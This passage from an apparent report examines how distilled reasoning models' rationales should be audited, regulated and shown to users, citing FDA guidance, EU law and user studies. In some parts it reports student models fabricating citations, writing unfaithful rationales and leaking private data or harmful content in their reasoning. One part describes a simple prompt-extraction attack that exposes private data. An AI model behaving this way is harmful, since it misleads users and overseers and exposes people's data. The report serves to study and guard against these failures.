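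Abstention is also weak against inherited errors. If thousands of training rationales contained the same false claim, the student will probably repeat it in all 20 samples, and the answer will appear certain. The errors that remain after abstention are likely to include many that the teacher shares, so using the teacher as the next check would help least with these errors.

### Sources and expert review

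A system can also retrieve passages from a trusted collection and show them beside its recommendation, so the reader can check the recommendation against text the student model didn't write. The People's Liberation Army General Hospital in Beijing, for example, combined R1 with a local knowledge base. The software should copy each passage directly from the collection, because a student model asked for references may make them up. Two of the 27 studies that Jiang, Wang and colleagues reviewed reported fabricated citations.

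Even with retrieval, the student model can misread a passage or apply a guideline for adults to a child, and someone has to remove outdated guidelines. The hospital surveys contain no evidence on whether retrieval reduced errors in practice, so its main advantage for now is saving the reviewer time.

Expert review of every case is the most flexible precaution, but also the most expensive. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases a month take about 833 hours, which is full-time work for five or six people. Review is also much less useful when the reviewer tends to accept whatever the system proposes. Operators can spend less by reviewing all the high-risk cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample can't protect patients whose cases aren't reviewed, but operators can use it to check whether the error rate is rising.

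### Records of versions, and retesting

To trace a fault in a student to its source, the developer needs a record of the teacher's exact version, the prompts it received, whether it saw the gold answers, the filter and any judge model, the final set of rationales, the student's base model and the training settings. The record should also include the running system's compression, prompt, retrieval collection and abstention threshold.

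The rationales themselves are worth keeping, and they take up little space. Even DeepSeek's 395,000 mathematics examples would need only about 10 gigabytes as plain text. If a company withdraws a commercial teacher, the developer can no longer use it to generate new rationales or trace the student's errors, and the stored text may be the only evidence left. If a developer learns that a teacher was wrong about a drug, the same records can be used to find every student trained on its rationales about that drug.

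The developer should test the system again after any change to the teacher, the data or the student. Even repeating the same training can produce a different model, as Lee and colleagues' uneven results with Qwen3-1.7B showed. The developer should therefore test the copy that will be used, after compression, rather than rely on an earlier copy's score.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors change. Suppose the old and new students both get 950 of 1,000 test cases right, but 30 that the old one got right are now wrong and 30 that it got wrong are now right. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old system would then look for errors in some of the wrong cases. Running both versions on the same cases and reading the 60 that changed reveals this. A full retest should also cover the reasoning, and auditing a hundred or more rationales per version takes an expert several working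 days.

### What the law requires of explanations

Three bodies of law bear on whether a student model's rationale is good enough to give people, and their requirements differ. None of the provisions below mentions distillation, so applying them to generated rationales is interpretation rather than settled law.

#### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, software that advises health professionals isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29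 January. Software that fails any criterion counts as a device and is subject to the FDA's rules for devices.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. A student model's rationale can help with the facts about the patient. The account of the software has to come from the developer's records, because the student's output isn't a reliable source on how the training data was selected or what an audit found.

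Whether the rationale can count as the "basis" for a recommendation depends on what that word means. If it means the process that produced the recommendation, a clinician who reads an unfaithful rationale is not reviewing the basis. If it means the evidence that justifies the recommendation, a rationale with true statements and real sources might be enough, however the student reached its answer. The guidance supports both readings, since it calls for the logic or methods that the software relied on as well as the underlying sources, such as dated clinical guidelines. The safer course is to satisfy both by showing sources that a clinician can check and testing whether the rationale influences the recommendation.

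A distilled system could fail the FDA's criteria in two other ways. First, a student model trained on questions with one right answer tends to give one answer, while the third criterion calls for software to offer options instead of a specific directive. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Second, the FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because the system didn't prompt them. The law firm Covington (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026) objects that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision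 is time-critical, and lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on public benefits, as well as many medical devices. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly and override it.

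These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed in 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, at which point all the requirements apply. Retraining a student on a new teacher's rationales could well be such a change, which is another reason to keep version records.

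On a natural reading of Article 14, a rationale alone would not satisfy it. A rationale might help an overseer interpret an output, but only if it reflects how the student model reached that output. It doesn't describe the system's general limits, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may make the overseer less inclined to override it. An audit report and a list of known weaknesses would help the overseer more than a longer explanation of each case.

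Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly and adversely affects them. If asked, the organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the part the system played in it, so a bank can't simply forward the student model's text. The text might include a low income as a reason, but it wouldn't show whether the loan officer relied on the text or had other reasons.

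It is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended start dates, which postpone the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, which grants the right, is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections.

#### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

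The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right concerning decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The Omnibus leaves that law intact. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A brief human sign-off may therefore not be enough to avoid the rule.

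In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what people can ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the assessment.

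The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, and the complexity of the system didn't excuse Dun & Bradstreet from explaining it. If the actual result differed from the one the company had communicated, it also had to explain why. A company can't refuse just by claiming trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

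The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that an explanation be faithful. A rationale that gives plausible grounds for refusing a contract would not meet that requirement if the decision was based on other data. The student's full reasoning would probably be inadequate too, even if it were faithful, because thousands of words of working are neither concise nor easy to understand.

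The Court also wrote that, for profiling like this, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation is more promising because an operator can produce it without trusting the rationale, by altering one fact and running the case again. Suppose a student model refuses an applicant with a monthly income of €1,900 in 19 of 20 runs, but accepts the same applicant in 18 of 20 runs when the income is €2,300. The operator can then tell the applicant that a higher income would probably have changed the decision. Changing the postcode or the name in the same way might reveal influences that the rationale leaves out.

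This method detects only the influences that someone thinks to test, and a language model may react to an irrelevant change in wording. Some changes also make no sense alone, such as raising income without changing the tax record. But the method shows what the system does with an applicant's data, and the applicant can use the results to decide whether to correct a fact or challenge the decision.

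## Deciding what reasoning to show to users

A law may require an operator to explain a decision, but it rarely specifies how much of the student model's reasoning people should see. In the SCoTD paper, Li and colleagues advised caution about displaying rationales, and researchers have since run several experiments on how readers respond to them. Explanations tend to make people accept an answer whether or not it is right. They seem to help people catch errors mainly when all the information needed for checking is visible.

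### How often readers notice a flaw

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 American crowdworkers one case each, consisting of a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the situations.

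The researchers took sound rationales written by GPT-4V and introduced one error into most of them. Each error was an omission of an important step, a contradiction between two steps, or an invented detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

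| Planted error | Readers who flagged an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers who missed an error treated the flawed rationale almost like a sound one, with average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. Those who flagged an error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Noticing an error may lower agreement and trust, but people who dislike a verdict may also look harder for mistakes.

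The results for right and wrong verdicts support that suspicion. When the verdict matched the benchmark, readers flagged 31% of the rationales with omissions and 4% of the sound ones. When it didn't, they flagged 48% of those with omissions and 27% of the sound ones. A mismatch made readers more suspicious of both kinds of rationale, but no better at telling them apart. This matters for distilled students because the medical audit found many false steps behind right answers, and readers flag the fewest rationales when the answer is right.

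Park and colleagues also varied the rationales' tone, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "obvious"). Readers flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include the sound rationales, because the three kinds of flawed rationale alone average 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for omissions.

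#### What this means for 1,000 rationales

Suppose a system produces 1,000 rationales, of which 200 have an omission and 800 are sound. At the rates in the table, readers would flag 79 of the 200 and 124 of the 800, so only 39% of the flagged rationales would be flawed. The 121 flawed rationales they missed would make up 15% of those they let through, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

A second reader would be of limited help. If two people read each rationale independently and either could flag it, they would catch about 127 of the 200 omissions but also flag about 229 sound rationales.

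The rates in the example come from an unusual setting. Park and colleagues chose moral judgments as a worst case because readers can't look up the answer. The crowdworkers had no decision to make and no stake in the outcome. The rationales came from a large model and each had one planted error, whereas a distilled student may write several false statements in a single rationale. Some readers may also have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating. On the other hand, the study asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Users of a real system get no such reminder, so they could detect even fewer errors.

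### Explanations compared with sources

The clearest comparison for factual questions is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people answered hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot offered them an answer, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

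The table gives the share of cases in which participants submitted the chatbot's answer as their own. The last two columns apply those shares to a hypothetical system that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

| Display | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 295 | 78 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 196 | 83 |
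| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 239 | 68 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 181 | 77 |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. They also discouraged further questions. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, adding an explanation cut the share of participants who would have asked a follow-up from 65.3% to 27.6%. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

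In the invented system, adding sources works better than showing the answer alone or only an explanation, unless the main worry is that users will reject right answers. Deciding whether to include an explanation with the sources is harder. Leaving it out prevents about 9 wrong acceptances but causes about 58 more rejections of right answers, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for a system that suggests drug doses, but not for a shop's product search.

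The exact ratio is unlikely to hold for other tasks. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so participants agreed with the chatbot more often when it was wrong. The sources in the study were also real and relevant, but participants clicked on them in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some said that links alone made an answer seem more credible. Links to irrelevant or invented sources could therefore do harm.

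#### Contradictions as a warning

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One stated that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. With only three inconsistent explanations, the questions may account for some of the difference.

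If the effect is real, a visible contradiction is useful to readers. The magnet rationale rules out roofing nails and then chooses them, which gives a reader reason to doubt the answer. Training a student model to make its reasoning agree with its answer, or having another model edit the reasoning before display, could remove the contradiction without correcting the answer.

### Raw reasoning from a reasoning model

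*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each display was tested with 25 people.

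| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted more right answers with the raw reasoning than without it, and accepted wrong answers at the same rate. These results are more favorable to raw reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, the display with which participants accepted the fewest wrong answers.

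Each of these acceptance rates is based on only about 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two-sided display and the answer alone about 30% of the time. It would produce the higher acceptance of right answers with raw reasoning only about 1 time in 40, but that result isn't firm either, because there were several displays to compare and each person made four such judgments.

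The helpfulness ratings are more informative. Participants found the raw reasoning the least helpful, which fits the low clarity ratings that readers gave R1's text in Bhambri and colleagues' study. When participants called the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they called it unhelpful. A product team that chooses its display by satisfaction scores could easily pick the one that best persuades people of wrong answers.

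### A case where reasoning helped

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people recruited in university classes look for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and reading problems. The solutions came in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions. When it was divided into subproblems, they found 90.5% of the errors but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

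The participants' preferences were again a poor guide. Slightly more of them preferred the format with a plan (26%) than the plain steps (22%).

The sample is small. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so 95.5% probably means that participants found 21 of 22 errors. Still, the contrast with Park and colleagues' results is too large to dismiss, and it is probably due to the materials. The solutions had only about four steps, and the problem and any supporting text were on the screen. The planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, not omissions, so readers could find them by checking each step against the text on the screen.

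Readers can check a distilled student model's reasoning when it adds up an invoice, but when it writes that a symptom rules out a disease, they can't check that claim unless the display includes a source.

### What people check without being asked

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to answers without being prompted to judge them, as they are in experiments. They used 489,283 pairs of an assistant's response and the user's next message, taken from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users had either shared these conversations publicly or agreed to their collection.

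In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies. In the rest, they continued without questioning it. Some of them may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the records can't show, and users who asked for evidence didn't necessarily end up with a correct answer.

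The checking was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a check or an objection in more than 70% of replies. This group included 14.0% of conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that opened with a request for information, and 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. People may check technical advice more because they soon find out when it doesn't work. Someone reading a diagnosis or a credit assessment doesn't find out as quickly.

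The assistants gave users little to check. Of their responses, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. A small manual review suggested that a third of the apparent appeals were false matches, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, still far above 1.33%. A student model trained on such text could easily learn to write "according to guidelines" without naming any.

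Visible reasoning was not consistently linked to how users scrutinized answers. In one of the two collections of conversations, it was more strongly associated with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence, and in the other the reverse was true. These are correlations across different products and users, so an operator can't infer from them what would happen if it turned on visible reasoning.

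### Changing the display as trust changes

An interface could also adapt to how much each person trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing artificial patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

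When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, up from 40%.

The researchers then adjusted the display to each participant's trust. When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its recommendation. In these cases, wrongful rejections fell by 13% to 31% across the experiments, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the assistant added reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. Wrongful acceptances then fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. A compulsory ten-second pause before the final decision also helped people with high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people with low trust.

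Always showing explanations worked less well, and always showing supporting ones even lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

The method is hard to transfer to a working system. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and attempts to infer it from their behaviour were not accurate enough. They also learned the right answer each time, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. Showing supporting explanations only to people who doubt the system also raises an ethical problem, because the aim is to persuade them, and when a student model's explanations are often false, the doubters may be right. The pause and the reasons against the recommendation carry less of that risk, so they would be safer to try first.

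### Private data and unsafe text in the rationale

A rationale may also contain private information that should not be displayed. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models the profile of an invented person, with 26 items such as age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. The model had to decide whether to share a given item, and was instructed to write placeholders instead of private details while reasoning.

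Four student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, used real private data in 51% to 54% of their rationales despite being instructed not to. R1 itself did so in 49%, and the range across all the reasoning models tested was 19% to 78%. Most of the leaks were simple repetition, such as a model writing down a person's age while considering whether to reveal it.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully prevent private data from leaking. On average, 5.55% of the models' final answers included stray reasoning, and the rate for one model reached 26.4%. A crude attack that asked the model to repeat its earlier text extracted additional private data in 24.7% of cases. Green and colleagues also tried replacing private details in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. For the four R1 students, this raised the share of answers without an improper disclosure by only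 2 to 6 points, and lowered the proportion of appropriate items they disclosed by 12 to 15 points.

Longer reasoning can reduce privacy leaks in the answer while exposing more private data in the reasoning itself. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers protected privacy better by about 10 points, but the share of rationales containing private data rose by about 12 points. An operator who tested only the answers would conclude that privacy had improved.

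Other tests measured how often the rationale alone gives something away:

- *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that protected records appeared only in the reasoning in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B leaked less in its answers (42%, down from 55%), but 65% of its replies exposed protected data somewhere. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.
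- *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) covers 4,000 attempts by four models at tasks designed to tempt them into piecing together sensitive conclusions. The conclusion appeared only in the reasoning in 440 cases, or 11.0%. In 3,257 cases it appeared in the answer, so hiding the reasoning would have left most of the leaks in place.

Whether such text does harm depends on who reads it. A patient isn't harmed by seeing her own age in a rationale. But a rationale can do harm when an assistant acts for one person and shows its reasoning to another, or when a rationale about one customer draws on another customer's records.

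Summarizing a model's reasoning doesn't reliably remove private information. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret password in its answers, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface supplied.

There is much less evidence on dangerous content, such as instructions for causing harm. Green and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that found that open reasoning models, including R1, often write harmful material in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe, but Green and colleagues don't give a rate. An operator can measure the rate for its own student by sending it a set of harmful requests, running the same content filter on the rationale and the answer separately, and counting the cases where the rationale fails but the answer passes. If the operator checked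 only the answers, users would see those rationales.

### What the large developers show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of their leading models' reasoning, not the raw reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues in May 2026. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models also write a commentary for the reader. This is separate from the reasoning that precedes the answer and may not describe how the model reached that answer. DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning is available, which is why Palod and colleagues could use it in their experiment.

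Leaks and unreadable text are plausible reasons to hold back raw reasoning. There is also a commercial reason, since a competitor would need the full rationales to distil the model. These reasons don't settle the question for the operator of a distilled student. An open student produces its full reasoning by default, and the operator has to decide what to do with it.

### Choosing what to display

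| Display | What it protects against | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Persuasive false reasoning, leaks through the rationale | Grounds for contesting the answer, and any visible warning signs |
| Answer with sources | Claims that the source contradicts | How the student got from the source to the answer |
| Short explanation, checked separately | False statements that the check can detect | The student's own working, and whatever the check misses |
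| Summary of the rationale | Length and repetition | Hesitation, false starts and contradictions |
| Full rationale on request | Suspicion that the operator is concealing something | Little of the text, but serious errors may be lost in its length |

Showing an answer without reasons works well when people can test the result directly, such as a program with a good set of tests. For most other consequential uses, Kim and colleagues' results support adding sources. The software should link each source to the claim it supports and open it at the relevant passage, because people often won't search a long document.

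A short explanation is useful only if the check can block it. In Palod and colleagues' study, a capable model wrote the one-sided explanations, and participants accepted more wrong answers with them than with any other display. The check therefore has to cover the answer as well as the explanation. If it finds a false statement, the system should withhold the explanation or pass the case to a person, not just reword the sentence to read well.

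Models can do some of this checking, but like people, they often miss omissions. Park and colleagues gave six models that can read images the same rationales as their human readers. The models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. The results depended heavily on the prompt. Asking a general question about errors revealed 31% of omissions, while describing the types of error revealed 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of the sound rationales. Asking only about omissions revealed 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound rationales.

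In the earlier example, a model given the second prompt would catch 158 of the 200 omissions and wrongly flag 160 of the 800 sound rationales. That is twice as many omissions as the human readers caught, with slightly more false alarms. Naming the kinds of error to look for might help human reviewers too, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

A summary is the easiest display to read but perhaps the hardest to interpret, because the model that writes it can introduce its own errors or turn a confused rationale into a neat argument. A summary of the magnet rationale might read "Magnets attract certain metals, so the answer is roofing nails". That is true, but it hides the fact that the student had just denied it. The operator should compare a sample of summaries with the originals and count how many contradictions and expressions of doubt were left out.

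#### Disclosure and restraint

The argument for showing people the full rationale is strongest when the decision affects them. A person refused a loan may spot that the rationale gives the wrong income or mentions someone else's debt, which bank staff may not know enough about the applicant to notice. Outside researchers can also find patterns that the developer missed, such as a false rule that recurs in hundreds of cases. If an operator keeps all the reasoning to itself, everyone else has to trust the operator's own audit.

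But the reasoning shown may be false, too long to read, full of other people's data, or unrelated to the actual basis for the decision. A confident rationale can also discourage someone with good grounds for an appeal from filing one.

Different readers need different information, so the operator need not show them all the same display. An auditor with time and training should have the full rationale and the results of tests on whether the rationale affects the student's answers. The person affected needs to know which facts about them the system used, where those facts came from, and which changes would have altered the result. If that person asks for the full rationale, the operator can remove other people's data and provide it along with a plain statement that it is machine-written, may contain errors and may not describe how the system reached its decision. None of the experiments tested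 whether such a statement makes readers more careful, so it can't replace the other precautions.

An archive of full rationales kept for auditors may hold more private data than the answers do, so the operator has to limit who can open it and for how long.

#### Testing the display on its own readers

Results from crowdworkers and trivia questions can suggest which displays to try, but the operator should test them with the people who will use the system. The test should mix sound cases with the student's own errors, collected in an audit of its reasoning. The main results are how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The operator should report these separately, because an average would hide the pattern that Kim and colleagues found with explanations.

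Such a test needs more people per display than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 68% in how often readers accept wrong answers, the size of the effect that sources had on their own, the operator needs about 305 judgments of wrong answers for each display. If every reader judges four wrong answers, that takes somewhat more than 76 readers per display, because one person's judgments tend to be alike. A hospital with 20 doctors can't run that test alone, but it could pool results with other hospitals that use the same system, or have each doctor judge more cases under every display in random order.
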